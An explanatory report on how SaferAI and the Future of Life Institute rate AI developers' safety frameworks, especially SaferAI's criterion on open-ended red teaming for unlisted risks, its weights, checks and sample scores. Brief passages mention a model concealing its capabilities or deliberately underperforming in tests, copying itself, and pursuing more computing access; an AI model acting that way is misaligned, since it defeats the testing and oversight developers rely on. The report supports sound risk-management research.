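# How external safety ratings score AI developers' search for risks not on their lists

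## Safety frameworks, unlisted risks and the organisations that rate them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its version a responsible scaling policy, OpenAI a preparedness framework and Google DeepMind a frontier safety framework. Most of these documents centre on a short list of dangers, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Two nonprofits, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, publish ratings of how developers manage risk, including whether they search for dangers missing from their own lists.

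Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, counts eleven later adopters in its commentary *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Much of that growth followed the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where developers pledged to publish such policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study, lists twelve developers that kept the pledge: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six more had pledged but not published a framework (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework.

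### Why a named list can miss a danger

A risk domain is a named category of danger that a framework covers. Nine of the twelve developers monitor two to four risk domains. The usual ones are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, which includes AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

For each risk domain in its framework, the developer picks a capability that would signal danger, sets a threshold for it, tests new models against the threshold, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model crosses it. In the cyber domain, the threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. The safeguards might be closer monitoring of users and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.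 A risk outside the framework's domains has no test or threshold, so a developer can follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model.

Suppose a developer's framework names only biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its next model stays below both thresholds but is far better than its predecessor at winning people's trust. After release, a fraudster uses it to hold thousands of patient, personal conversations with pensioners at once. Nobody at the company broke a rule, but none of the required tests measured persuasion, so no test result could have delayed the release.

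Developers disagree about whether manipulation belongs on the list. Google DeepMind added it in an update to its framework, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes this change among the company's progress highlights. In SaferAI's study of twelve developers, only Google DeepMind covered all four domains that SaferAI expects, and most of the other eleven gave no reason for omitting at least one.

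There are respectable reasons for a short list, though. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for admitting a domain, including that the danger be plausible, severe and measurable. Cohere, a Canadian developer, rejects radiological and nuclear risks and self-replication because, it says, research on them lacks mature methods and clear accounts of how the harm would occur. A threshold does need something to measure, but a newly noticed danger will rarely have an accepted test, so a rule that admits only measurable dangers tends to exclude the ones a search would find.

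Searching for unlisted risks before release matters less if new dangers first appear as small incidents, because a developer can watch for those incidents after release and add to its list. Older high-risk industries largely learned this way, from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that frontier AI developers can rely on this, because some of the harms could be irreversible or global, capabilities can improve fast and unpredictably, and a model might conceal what it can do during testing. These possibilities don't establish that the next unlisted danger will be catastrophic, but they are a reason to look before release as well as after.

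### What counts as an unlisted risk

An unlisted risk is one that the developer's framework does not yet name. It can be a whole new domain, like manipulation in the example above, or a new route to harm inside a domain that the framework already covers. A search for either counts under SaferAI's rubric, which uses the term "unknown risk" before a model's release and "novel risk" afterwards.

SaferAI gives an example of the second sense. Suppose a new model can take in much more text at once than earlier models could, and as a result handles tasks without being given worked examples. The list of domains stays the same, but a would-be attacker who once needed training to use a set of technical papers might now give them to the model instead. The developer's earlier assessment of who could use the model's biology skills, and for what, would then be out of date.

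Risk managers call that picture a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a model's capability could lead to a specific harm. A good one specifies the attacker, the steps they must complete, where the AI system helps, and the resulting damage. In an example from Meta's published framework, the outcome is the fully automated compromise of a corporate network that follows best security practice. Under that outcome, Meta describes a scenario in which an attacker does this for a purpose such as ransom, and names the capabilities that would make it possible.

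Risk models are the baseline for judging whether a route to harm is new. According to Stelling and colleagues, only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. Outsiders can see which domains the other ten developers leave out, but they have little way to tell whether a company had already considered a particular route within a domain.

A risk missing from a developer's list may also be one that others already know about. Researchers have written about manipulation by AI systems for years, for example, and a developer could quickly add it after reading their work. SaferAI therefore gives one score for how well a framework covers the dangers experts have already described and another for whether the developer commits to looking for dangers nobody has described. Most of what follows concerns the second score.

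### Searching without a target

The main method for that search is open-ended red teaming. In red teaming, experts attack a system, or try to provoke harmful behaviour from it, to find its weaknesses. Much of this work tests for specified dangers, such as whether the model can write working attack code or give a novice real help with a pathogen, and compares the result with a threshold. In open-ended red teaming, testers look for dangers, or routes to danger, that nobody has specified. Given a few weeks with the model in the fraud example, such a team might have reported that the model was alarmingly good at gaining people's trust, which no one had asked them to check.

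A test for a named capability produces a score, while an open-ended search produces either a description of something unexpected or nothing. An empty result is hard to interpret, because the model may be harmless in the areas searched or the team may have had too little time, access or expertise. Outsiders will therefore find it much harder to judge whether a developer has searched well than whether it ran a given test.

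*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's own account of its first ratings, describes the search for unlisted risks as the first step of a framework, the one that adds new dangers to the list. Under this scheme, developers should read the existing literature and use open-ended red teaming to uncover possible new threats. They should then turn the findings into risk models, estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is, and set thresholds and safeguards accordingly.

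### The two raters

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, released its first ratings on 2 October 2024. They used a scale from 0, for non-existent risk management, to 5, for strong, and no company came close to 5. *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024), published in TIME, reported that Elon Musk's xAI performed worst and that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said the ratings were meant to set a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk.

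SaferAI rebuilt the method for its second round, which it released on 17 July 2025. The new method had 65 criteria, each scored from 0% to 100%, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The study of twelve frameworks by Stelling and colleagues, which SaferAI first posted in December 2025 and revised in 2026, uses the same number of criteria and the same scale. The revised version still scores Anthropic's framework of May 2025, because Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. The Future of Life Institute dates the latest update of SaferAI's online ranking to July 2026.

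As the study discloses, SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates that placed third of the twelve. That ranking could reflect favouritism, or simply that a company advised by the people who wrote the rubric will tend to do well on it.

The Future of Life Institute is an independent nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. It released its first AI Safety Index on 11 December 2024. The best grade was a C, for Anthropic, according to a summary by United Nations University. A second edition came out in the summer of 2025. The third, in December 2025, graded eight companies (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). The fourth, titled Summer 2026 and dated July 2026, covers nine companies and is the latest edition found.

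SaferAI scores the written commitments in a developer's safety framework against a rubric. The Future of Life Institute compiles a much broader file on each company, including news reports, answers to a survey and system cards, and a panel of outside experts grades the company on that file. A system card is the developer's own account, published with a model, of how it tested the model and what it found, whereas a framework states what the developer will do.

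SaferAI's 2024 ratings drew on all public documents, including system cards, but it later narrowed the scope on purpose. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework is a standing commitment, while a system card or research paper may describe something the company did once. They also point out that large companies publish more, which could tilt a broad assessment in their favour, and that system cards vary in depth even between models from the same developer. Their example, which bears directly on unlisted risks, is the open-ended red teaming that Anthropic described in a 2022 research paper. If the current framework doesn't mention the practice, a rater can't tell whether it continues or was an experiment the company dropped.

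Scoring written commitments is defensible, but it means a developer could run a serious open-ended search before every release, describe it in each system card, and still score nothing with SaferAI because its framework doesn't promise one. A developer that promised such a search and neglected it could still score well. The Index's review panel would at least have the system cards, although no formula sets how much weight reviewers give them.

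The raters' choice of material affects their rankings. SaferAI scores Meta above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, largely because Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release. The 2026 edition of the Index reverses that order, giving Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in both ratings, because SaferAI scores only developers that have a framework, while the Index also grades some that have none.

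The two raters are also not fully independent. The Index's section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, although the Index's own panel does the grading. When both raters find a framework weak, their agreement is therefore better read as two judgements of much the same evidence than as independent findings.

### Who the ratings are for

SaferAI names regulators, investors, civil society groups and businesses that build on AI models as its intended users. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends the Index to companies as a benchmark of how well a supplier governs itself, not as a certificate that a given model is safe. This shows who is meant to use the scores but gives little indication of how many regulators or investors do. The ratings matter more where frameworks have legal force. Under the European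 Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. If penalties depend on developers breaking their own commitments, a developer that never promised to look for unlisted risks has no such commitment to break, and one considering the promise has a legal reason to hesitate. An outside rubric can bring the omission to a regulator's notice, but it can't settle compliance, since SaferAI did not write its criteria to match the EU Code, though they resemble parts of it.

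## What SaferAI asks of a search for unknown risks before release

A developer that promises to look for unlisted risks before release earns credit under criterion 1.2 of SaferAI's rubric, "Identification of Unknown Risks (Open-ended red teaming)". A search by the developer's own staff counts for 70% of the criterion and a search by outsiders for 30%. Stelling and colleagues give three checks for each part in Appendix B of their study of twelve frameworks:

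- The developer commits to a process, dedicated to finding unknown risks, that takes place before release.
- It describes the resources, time and model access that the searchers will have, and justifies why these are adequate.
- It describes the expertise that the work needs, and explains why its searchers have it.

Neither part can substitute for the other, so a developer that hands the whole search to an excellent outside team can earn at most 30% of the criterion, while one that keeps the search in house can earn up to 70%. That split is debatable, because staff usually get the model earlier and can see more of it, but outsiders have less reason to overlook a problem that would delay a launch.

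### What it takes to meet the checks

The first check requires a "dedicated" process, meaning one that exists to find unknown risks. A developer's biology testers might find something unexpected during their usual work, but that wouldn't count.

A developer can easily make a commitment of this kind without giving much detail. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a template called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It is written in the voice of an imaginary developer and based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. Its summary includes a promise of open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviours. It also has sections on qualified evaluation teams and adequate evaluation resources, but their titles refer to model evaluations in general. A developer that used this template would probably still have to tell SaferAI who does the open-ended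 testing, for how long, and why that is enough. An earlier METR template has a separate section for "Exploratory research and open-ended red-teaming", which comes closer to a dedicated process.

SaferAI sets no minimum number of people, hours or model queries for the second check, so the check depends on the developer's justification. For a known danger, a developer can use a test result as evidence. Under METR's template, for example, the developer verifies that thousands of hours of red teaming cannot find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that bypasses a model's safeguards on almost any request. Those hours are informative because the testers know what they are looking for.

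An open-ended team has no such target, so a developer has to justify the team's budget some other way. It could show that the team had at least as much access as a well-resourced criminal would get, or that the team was no longer making significant new findings when it stopped. SaferAI doesn't specify which arguments it would accept, so two careful graders could reasonably disagree about the same six-week search.

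The expertise check has a similar problem, since a developer can't recruit specialists in a danger nobody has identified, but it is still useful. In the earlier example of a fraudster who uses a model to befriend pensioners, the developer's named tests covered biology and hacking. If the same biologists and hackers also formed its open-ended team, the developer would struggle to explain why they would notice the model's ability to win trust. A broader team, or one whose members have found unexpected hazards before, would be easier to defend.

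The checks for outsiders are nearly the same, but the term "open-ended" can mislead. SaferAI uses it for a search that isn't confined to predefined categories of risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, uses it for assessments in which outside testers choose their own methods to check a developer's safety claims. An outside laboratory could be free to choose how it tests a model's biology skills and still be testing only for biological weapons. That assessment would be open-ended by the Forum's definition but would earn no credit under SaferAI's criterion 1.2.

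### How a longer context window changes a known risk

The model in SaferAI's earlier example, which can take in much more text at once, has a longer context window. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains why this matters for biological weapons. Risk modelers might assume that an AI system helps an attacker with knowledge from its training. With a long enough context window, the system can also help with knowledge that the attacker supplies while using it.

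Suppose a developer has removed hazardous biology papers from its training data, a safeguard that also appears in METR's template. Its testers ask the model difficult questions about pathogens, and the model answers too few of them to cross the threshold. The next model has the same gaps in its knowledge but can read thirty long papers at once. An attacker who pastes in the missing papers might get detailed help, which the developer's test didn't measure because it was run without any papers. Biological risk was on the developer's list and the test result was accurate, but the test and the data filter both relied on an outdated risk model.

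An open-ended team could discover this by giving the model a folder of papers and seeing what it could do with them. Once someone has described the route, developers can write rules for it. METR's template includes one, which says the developer may require users to prove who they are if material they provide could substantially increase a model's chemical or biological capabilities. Long context windows are therefore no longer a good example of something a developer is likely to have missed.

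### Where the criterion comes from

The whole rubric is based on a paper by Campos and colleagues. SaferAI staff wrote most of the paper, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues turned its recommendations into criteria that a grader can score. For unknown risks, Campos and colleagues recommend extensive open-ended red teaming by both the developer's staff and third parties. The team should have appropriate expertise and adequate resources, time and access to the model. The rubric includes these requirements almost unchanged.

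Other recommendations did not carry over into the later checks. Campos and colleagues want a methodology that explores the system systematically for new hazards, but the checks cover only the team's purpose, means and skills, not how it decides where to look. A developer could meet all three without revealing whether its team works through the model's new features one by one or simply chats with it for a month. An open-ended search has no natural end point, so a description of what it covered would be some of the best evidence that it was serious.

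Campos and colleagues point to the system card for GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, as a foundation for such a methodology. SaferAI has since stopped counting system cards as evidence, so OpenAI would have to commit to the same practice in its framework to get credit for it.

The paper also recommends that a developer who finds a new and severe risk analyse it in stages, with closer review as the evidence mounts. Early on, the team might draw a fishbone diagram, a chart that sorts the possible causes of an event into branches. SaferAI scores this follow-up under a separate criterion, 1.3.2.2, which covers whether findings from red teaming lead to new risk modelling. Its example is a team that finds signs of instrumental reasoning, in which an AI model pursues an intermediate aim, such as access to more computers, because it would help with another goal. That finding would probably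 affect several risk models. Criterion 1.2 gives credit for the search whether or not the developer promises to act on the results.

Campos and colleagues place open-ended red teaming in the training phase. They argue that developers should do most of their risk management earlier, during planning, when there is less commercial pressure to cut corners to meet a release date. Open-ended red teaming needs an actual model, so it is one of only two tasks they leave for later, along with measuring the model against its thresholds. It therefore falls closer to launch than almost any other safety work, when a new finding is hardest to act on. SaferAI's check is less demanding than the paper about timing, since a search that begins after training has finished still takes place before release. That may be too late for some risks, as Campos and colleagues note that a loss of control could occur during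 training.

### The finer version of July 2025

SaferAI earlier scored criterion 1.2 in five items instead of two, according to the table of its scores that the Future of Life Institute published with the Summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, released on 17 July 2025. The split between staff and outsiders was already 70% to 30%, and multiplying the weights gives each item's share of the whole criterion.

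| Item in the July 2025 table | Weight within its part | Share of criterion 1.2 | In the later rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal: methodology, including resources, time and access | 70% | 49% | Inside a single internal score |
| Internal: expertise | 30% | 21% | Inside a single internal score |
| Third parties: expertise | 33% | 9.9% | Inside a single third-party score |
| Third parties: resources, time and access | 33% | 9.9% | Inside a single third-party score |
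| Third parties: non-interference with findings | 34% | 10.2% | Absent from criterion 1.2 |

Most of the difference comes from a merger of criteria. Graders used to give separate marks for a team's expertise and its resources, and now they give one mark for both. Readers can no longer tell from the score alone which of the two a developer is missing, although SaferAI also publishes written reasons for its scores. The merger also removed the word "methodology", which was the closest match to the systematic exploration that Campos and colleagues recommended.

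The loss of the non-interference item matters more. Campos and colleagues wanted developers to promise not to interfere with or suppress outside testers' findings, because outsiders may notice risks that staff have overlooked. Good access doesn't guarantee non-interference. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) includes one developer's account of how it works with outside testers. The developer tailored usage limits to the testers' needs, let them choose their own methods and did not log their prompts. But after the testers handed over their analyses and raw data, the developer's own experts rated how severe the harms were and wrote the reports internally. This arrangement would have made it easy to bury a finding, though nothing in the account suggests that the company did so.

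The later rubric does have a criterion on non-interference, numbered 3.2.3.2, in its section on sharing evaluation results. It requires developers to let outsiders write their own reports on assessments that measure a model against indicators of a known risk or test whether safeguards work, but an open-ended search does neither. Read literally, the current criteria would let a developer suppress an outside team's report of an unlisted danger without losing marks under either 1.2 or 3.2.3.2. SaferAI may not have intended this, and a grader might read the wording more generously, but it is a strange gap in a rubric that is meant to reward such discoveries.

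These changes seem to conflict with a claim in the study by Stelling and colleagues, who write that they "keep our methodology fixed" so that readers can follow each developer's progress as its framework changes. The two are consistent if the claim applies only from the study onwards, and the study's December 2025 and 2026 versions do have the same two parts with the same weights. Alternatively, the Future of Life Institute may have printed a draft that SaferAI had already revised, since SaferAI released its second round of ratings on the same day. Either way, a developer's marks on this criterion in the July table and in the study come from different rubrics, so a difference between them is weak evidence that the developer's framework got better or worse.

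### Why a better list earns separate credit

Criterion 1.2 is easy to confuse with the two before it, which also concern the risks a framework includes. Criterion 1.1.1 measures how well the framework covers risks that researchers have already described. SaferAI checks whether it includes the four usual domains and breaks loss of control down into more specific problems, such as deception or a model copying itself to other computers. A developer gets further credit for citing the literature or AI risk catalogues it used to draw up its list.

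Criterion 1.1.2 measures how well the developer explains what it left out. A developer that covers everything SaferAI expects, including the breakdown of loss of control, meets the criterion automatically. Otherwise, it needs a strong reason for each omission, based on scientific literature, its own threat modelling (if it is open about that work) or the judgement of named outside experts. A list with gaps can still satisfy criterion 1.1.1 if the developer scores above 50% for its reasons under 1.1.2.

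Campos and colleagues would let a developer exclude a risk only where scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The rubric is less strict, because a company's own analysis can be enough. This makes the criterion easier to apply in young fields where no consensus exists, but it also gives more weight to the opinion of the company that would have to do the extra testing.

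METR's template includes the kind of reasoning that criterion 1.1.2 rewards. It leaves radiological weapons out of its CBRN threshold because they would probably kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the hardest step is getting the material, which an AI model can't supply. Readers can check and dispute both arguments. But elsewhere the template has developers use their model cards, the same type of document as system cards, to record why they included or excluded risks. SaferAI would not count reasons that appear only there.

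A developer can gain under 1.1.1, but not under 1.2, by adding manipulation to its list. If it sets up an open-ended search without changing its list, it can gain only under 1.2. The criteria on known risks together count for twice as much as 1.2 in SaferAI's score for risk identification, so completing the list earns more credit than setting up an open-ended search and takes less work.

Under 1.1.2, SaferAI gives further credit to a developer that names risk categories it doesn't yet monitor and specifies what would make it start. Such a list is useful because it commits the developer to act on dangers that seem remote today. This provision is close to criterion 1.2, but 1.2 is about dangers that nobody at the company has thought of, and someone has to think of a category before listing it.

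### An invented passage that would meet every check

The passage in the left-hand column below is an invented example of framework text that addresses all six checks in criterion 1.2, three for staff and three for outsiders. The last two lines go beyond the criterion.

| Invented framework text | What the line does |
|---|---|
| "Before we release any frontier model, a standing team searches for dangers that this framework does not name. It looks for new risk domains and for new routes to harm within our existing ones." | Commits the developer to a dedicated internal process before release. Either kind of danger would have been enough. |
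| "Eight people work on the search full time for at least six weeks. They can use the final model, a version without safety training, and every tool we plan to offer customers." | Gives the internal team's resources, time and access. |
| "They stop only after two weeks without a significant new finding. In our last three searches, all such findings came in the first month." | Justifies those resources with a stopping rule and past results. |
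| "The work needs people who can recognise harm outside our named domains. The team therefore includes a fraud investigator, a psychologist, a power-grid engineer and two researchers who found unlisted risks in our earlier models." | Describes the expertise needed and explains why the internal team has it. |
| "An independent organisation also searches for unnamed dangers before release. It decides what to look for as well as how to look." | Commits the developer to a dedicated external process. The second sentence rules out a test confined to one known danger. |
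| "We fund five of its researchers for six weeks and give them the same access as our own team. Our past searches suggest that this is long enough for a newcomer to the model to find what our staff found." | Gives the outsiders' resources, time and access, with a justification. |
| "We require a record of discovering new AI hazards in at least three fields. Our current partner has published such findings in medicine, finance and education." | Describes the expertise needed from outsiders and explains why this organisation has it. |
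| "The organisation writes its own report and may publish it without our approval, after removing details that would help an attacker." | Earns nothing under the current criterion 1.2. It would have answered the non-interference item in the July 2025 table. |
| "If either team finds a significant new danger, we revise every affected risk model before release." | Earns credit under criterion 1.3.2.2, for acting on findings, and not under 1.2. |

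A developer can meet the checks with a passage this short. Most of the cost comes from employing the thirteen full-time researchers the passage describes and making the launch date depend on what they find.

It is less certain that SaferAI would award full marks. The passage gives a reason for the six weeks, but a grader has to judge whether three earlier searches are a good guide to a much more capable model. The new dangers of such a model might take longer to find, and a stopping rule based on its predecessors would then end the search too early. A developer could lengthen the search whenever a model's capabilities jump, but it would have to decide how large a jump requires a longer search.

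## How SaferAI turns a framework's text into a percentage

If a real developer adopted the invented passage above, SaferAI's graders would judge it on its wording alone, without checking that the eight searchers exist or asking what the team found last time. For each criterion, a grader collects the relevant sentences from the framework, chooses a percentage, explains the choice, and suggests improvements. If the framework has nothing on the subject, the entry reads "No relevant quotes found" and the developer normally gets 0%.

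### Which documents count

SaferAI now grades companies only on their frameworks, so that it scores standing commitments and compares the same kind of text across companies. Stelling and colleagues describe this as putting rigour ahead of scope.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a 2022 Anthropic paper on open-ended red teaming by Deep Ganguli and colleagues, could have counted toward Anthropic's score under the 2024 rule. It now counts only if Anthropic's framework also mentions the practice.

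SaferAI may not grade every framework a developer publishes. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, while its responsible scaling policy was still in force. SaferAI graded only the scaling policy, which it considered more comprehensive. If Anthropic had promised to search for unknown risks only in the compliance framework, it would have received no credit.

### The seven possible scores

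Graders choose from seven scores. The scores are closer together near both ends of the scale because, according to Stelling and colleagues, it takes more precision to tell no mention from a passing mention than to tell two middling answers apart. The table below gives an example of each score from the study. The examples for 10% to 75% all come from one criterion: whether a developer has described, at least in words, the most risk it is willing to accept.

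| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The developer doesn't mention the subject. | Amazon gives no reason for leaving manipulation off its list. |
| 10% | The developer shows awareness of the idea but gives almost no detail. | Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. |
| 25% | The developer has begun to think about the practice, but the details are sparse. | Amazon never states a limit, though its capability thresholds imply one. |
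| 50% | The developer has a structured approach with important gaps. | xAI sets a limit for misuse, at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control. |
| 75% | The developer gives substantial detail and leaves only minor gaps. | Meta describes the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in each of its risk domains. |
| 90% | The developer gives comprehensive detail, including difficult cases. | Amazon spends nearly three pages on its security measures and names specific encryption standards. |
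| 100% | The developer meets the highest standard SaferAI can envisage. | Anthropic ties the frequency of its tests both to fixed time intervals and to changes in computing power. |

A score of 100% means that a developer has described a practice, and committed to it, as fully as SaferAI could want. The graders don't inspect any implementation, although SaferAI's descriptions of these steps often mention "implementation" and Semafor summarised 100% as meaning that a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way.

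The percentages also can't be compared with the 2024 grades, because SaferAI has since changed the criteria and the evidence as well as the scale. In 2024 a company needed more than 4 out of 5 for SaferAI to call its risk management strong, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. A 4 out of 5 from that round doesn't translate into 80% now.

No general formula converts the checks under a criterion into one of the seven scores. Some criteria have a partial rule. For example, when graders assess whether a developer has shown that its security measures are good enough, they can't give more than 50% unless the developer provides its evidence before it needs the measures. Criterion 1.2, on unknown risks, has no such rule. If a developer commits to an internal search before release but doesn't describe the team's resources or expertise, it meets one check out of three, and a grader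 could defend either 25% or 50%.

### Why "may" earns less than "will"

SaferAI scores "we may consider" lower than "we will". One purpose of a framework is to let staff, regulators and the public examine a company's plans before a danger arises, and they can't hold a company to something it has only said it might do.

Stelling and colleagues don't specify how many points a framework loses for using "may", but two companies rewrote their frameworks during the study and lost marks for it. Google DeepMind had written that it would update its safety case, a structured argument that a model is acceptably safe, through red teaming and revised threat models. In the next version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Partly because of this change, SaferAI lowered the company's score for monitoring its safeguards. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places between February and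 August 2025. These and other changes lowered its scores for outside checks on its safeguards, external audits, incident response and information sharing.

The first line of the invented passage commits a standing team to search for unnamed dangers before every release. If the developer made the same edit and wrote that the team "may search" for them, the passage would probably fail the first check under criterion 1.2, which requires a commitment.

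An outside auditor can make up for some soft wording by verifying what a company does. SaferAI rewards such audits under some criteria, but none of the checks in criterion 1.2 mentions them.

### One scorer and two reviewers

One researcher first scored three of the four dimensions, including risk identification, which contains criterion 1.2. A second researcher scored the fourth, governance. Two more then reviewed every score to check whether the reasoning was sound and the graders had treated all developers consistently. The team kept revising until few disagreements remained. When a company updated its framework, the team rescored the affected criteria and rechecked the other companies' scores.

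Grading 12 developers on 65 criteria required 780 scores. Stelling and colleagues published more than 100,000 words of reasoning and advice with the scores, and they acknowledge that reasonable graders might disagree about whether a given passage meets a check.

Four people worked on the scores, but the reviewers started from the first researcher's marks instead of scoring independently. This makes one person's misreading of a vague sentence more likely to go uncorrected. If two people had scored each framework without seeing each other's results, readers could have learned how often they agreed. SaferAI partly makes up for this by publishing its reasoning, so anyone can read the quoted sentences and decide whether they deserve the mark.

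### Amazon's "red teaming network"

Amazon's framework includes two sentences under the label "Learning from our red teaming network". In the first, Amazon writes that it continues to build its "strong network of internal and external red teamers", some of whom have deep expertise in risks related to critical capabilities. In the second, it credits these experts with "surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities" and with helping it identify and apply safeguards.

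For those two sentences, SaferAI gave Amazon 10% on both the internal and third-party parts of criterion 1.2. SaferAI's graders relied mostly on the phrase about early insights. They took it as a sign that Amazon understands that probing a model can reveal something new about what it can do. They also noted that Amazon doesn't necessarily commit to a process for finding new risks. This assessment is very close to the scale's definition of 10%, which is awareness of an idea with almost no detail.

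The graders' reasoning for the third-party part is nearly identical, except that they also credited Amazon with seeing a benefit in using outsiders. Without the words "and external", Amazon would have had little basis for any credit on that part.

The gaps are easier to see when the passage is set against the three checks.

| Check | What Amazon wrote | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated search before release | Red teamers provide early insights into emerging critical capabilities. | A commitment to look for unknown risks, and any indication of when the search takes place |
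| Adequate resources, time and access | Nothing beyond the statement that the network is strong | The size of the team, the length of the search, the access it gets to the model, and reasons why these are enough |
| Suitable expertise | Some red teamers have deep expertise in risks related to critical capabilities. | An account of the skills that a search for unknown risks needs, and of why this team has them |

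Even 10% could be too high. Amazon uses "critical capability" for an ability that could create severe risks, and its framework sets thresholds for such abilities in three domains: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Experts in those risks specialize in dangers already on the list. Amazon may use "emerging critical capabilities" to mean only that a new model is becoming better at hacking, which the company tests for anyway. A strict grader who read the sentence that way could give 0%, while a lenient one could argue that a working network of red teamers shows Amazon has started to act, and give 25%.

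SaferAI recommends that Amazon explicitly commit to a process for identifying new risk domains, and new or changed risk models within its existing domains. It also recommends that Amazon describe the methodology and expertise of its internal and external teams. Amazon could probably earn a higher mark by adding one sentence to its framework, such as "Before each release, this network searches for dangers outside our three named domains."

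But SaferAI doesn't advise Amazon to describe its red teamers' resources, time or access to the model, so the company could follow the recommendation closely and still fail the second check. SaferAI most likely wrote the recommendation with the July 2025 version of the rubric in mind, where "methodology" included all three. A developer that wants full marks should therefore work from the checks as well as the recommendations.

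SaferAI quotes the same two sentences under criterion 1.3.2.2, which assesses whether a developer uses red-team findings to update its risk models. Amazon scored 0% on this criterion. It links its red teamers' insights to safeguards but doesn't mention using them in risk modelling.

Another passage in Amazon's framework arguably comes closer to a promise to look for unlisted risks. Amazon commits to working with governments, experts and other companies so that its thresholds and tests account for "evolving (and potentially new) threats". SaferAI counted this passage towards the criterion on whether outsiders validate the company's risk models, where Amazon scored 25%, rather than towards criterion 1.2. That is defensible, because Amazon is describing how it will keep up with outside developments, and criterion 1.2 covers risks that could arise from the model itself. Still, a developer's score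 can depend on which criterion a grader assigns a sentence to.

### What 10% adds to the total

SaferAI multiplies each score by a weight that reflects how important it considers the criterion, then adds up the results. Risk identification counts for 25% of a developer's total, and criterion 1.2 counts for 20% of risk identification. Since 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, a perfect score on criterion 1.2 adds 5 points to a total out of 100. The internal search provides up to 3.5 of those points and the third-party search up to 1.5.

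For Amazon, the calculation runs as follows:

- **Criterion 1.2:** (0.7 × 10%) + (0.3 × 10%) = 10%
- **Contribution to risk identification:** 0.20 × 10 = 2 points
- **Contribution to the total:** 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 points

The two sentences about red teaming add only half a point to Amazon's total of 18%, but they account for 2 of the 11 points it scores for risk identification.

The five points for employing a team of full-time searchers would be enough to change the ranking, because the best total in the study is only 34%. OpenAI, which scores 33% overall and 0% on criterion 1.2, would overtake Anthropic if it earned full marks there and nothing else changed. Full marks would raise Amazon to about 22%, above both Meta and Google DeepMind. A grader's choice between 25% and 50% for an internal search moves a developer's total by about 0.9 points, which could also separate two companies in the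 middle of the table, where scores are close.

SaferAI gives much less weight to what happens after the search. Criterion 1.3.2.2, on updating risk models in response to findings, is worth at most 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.006, or 0.6 points. A developer can earn about eight times as much for promising to look for unknown risks as for promising to revise its risk models when it finds one. This is strange, since a search protects nobody if the company ignores the results. Other SaferAI criteria cover safeguards and release decisions, but mostly for risks that the developer already tracks.

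The rubric doesn't always use a simple weighted sum. For security measures, a developer's score can come entirely from outside verification if that score is higher than the one for its own measures and evidence. Criterion 1.2 has no such alternative.

### How a developer can lead with 0% on unknown risks

In the score for risk identification, known risks count for 40%, unknown risks for 20% and risk modelling for 40%. A developer that gets nothing for unknown risks can therefore still reach 80% for risk identification. No developer has come near that figure, but OpenAI and Meta have both led on risk identification with 0% on unknown risks. OpenAI has the highest score of the twelve developers in the study, and Meta had the highest of the five in the July 2025 table that the Future of Life Institute published.

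| Developer | Known risks | Unknown risks | Risk modelling | Calculation | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in the study | 63% | 0% | 18% | (0.4 × 63) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.4 × 18) | 32% |
| Meta, in July 2025 | 13% | 0% | 69% | (0.4 × 13) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.4 × 69) | 33% |

OpenAI led mainly because of its list of risks, which divides loss of control into several more specific problems, such as a model copying itself or deliberately underperforming in tests. Meta scored poorly on its list but very well on risk modelling, with 90% for using and publishing risk models and 75% for the precision of its method. Neither company received any credit for looking for dangers beyond those it had already identified, which is what many readers would expect "risk identification" to mean.

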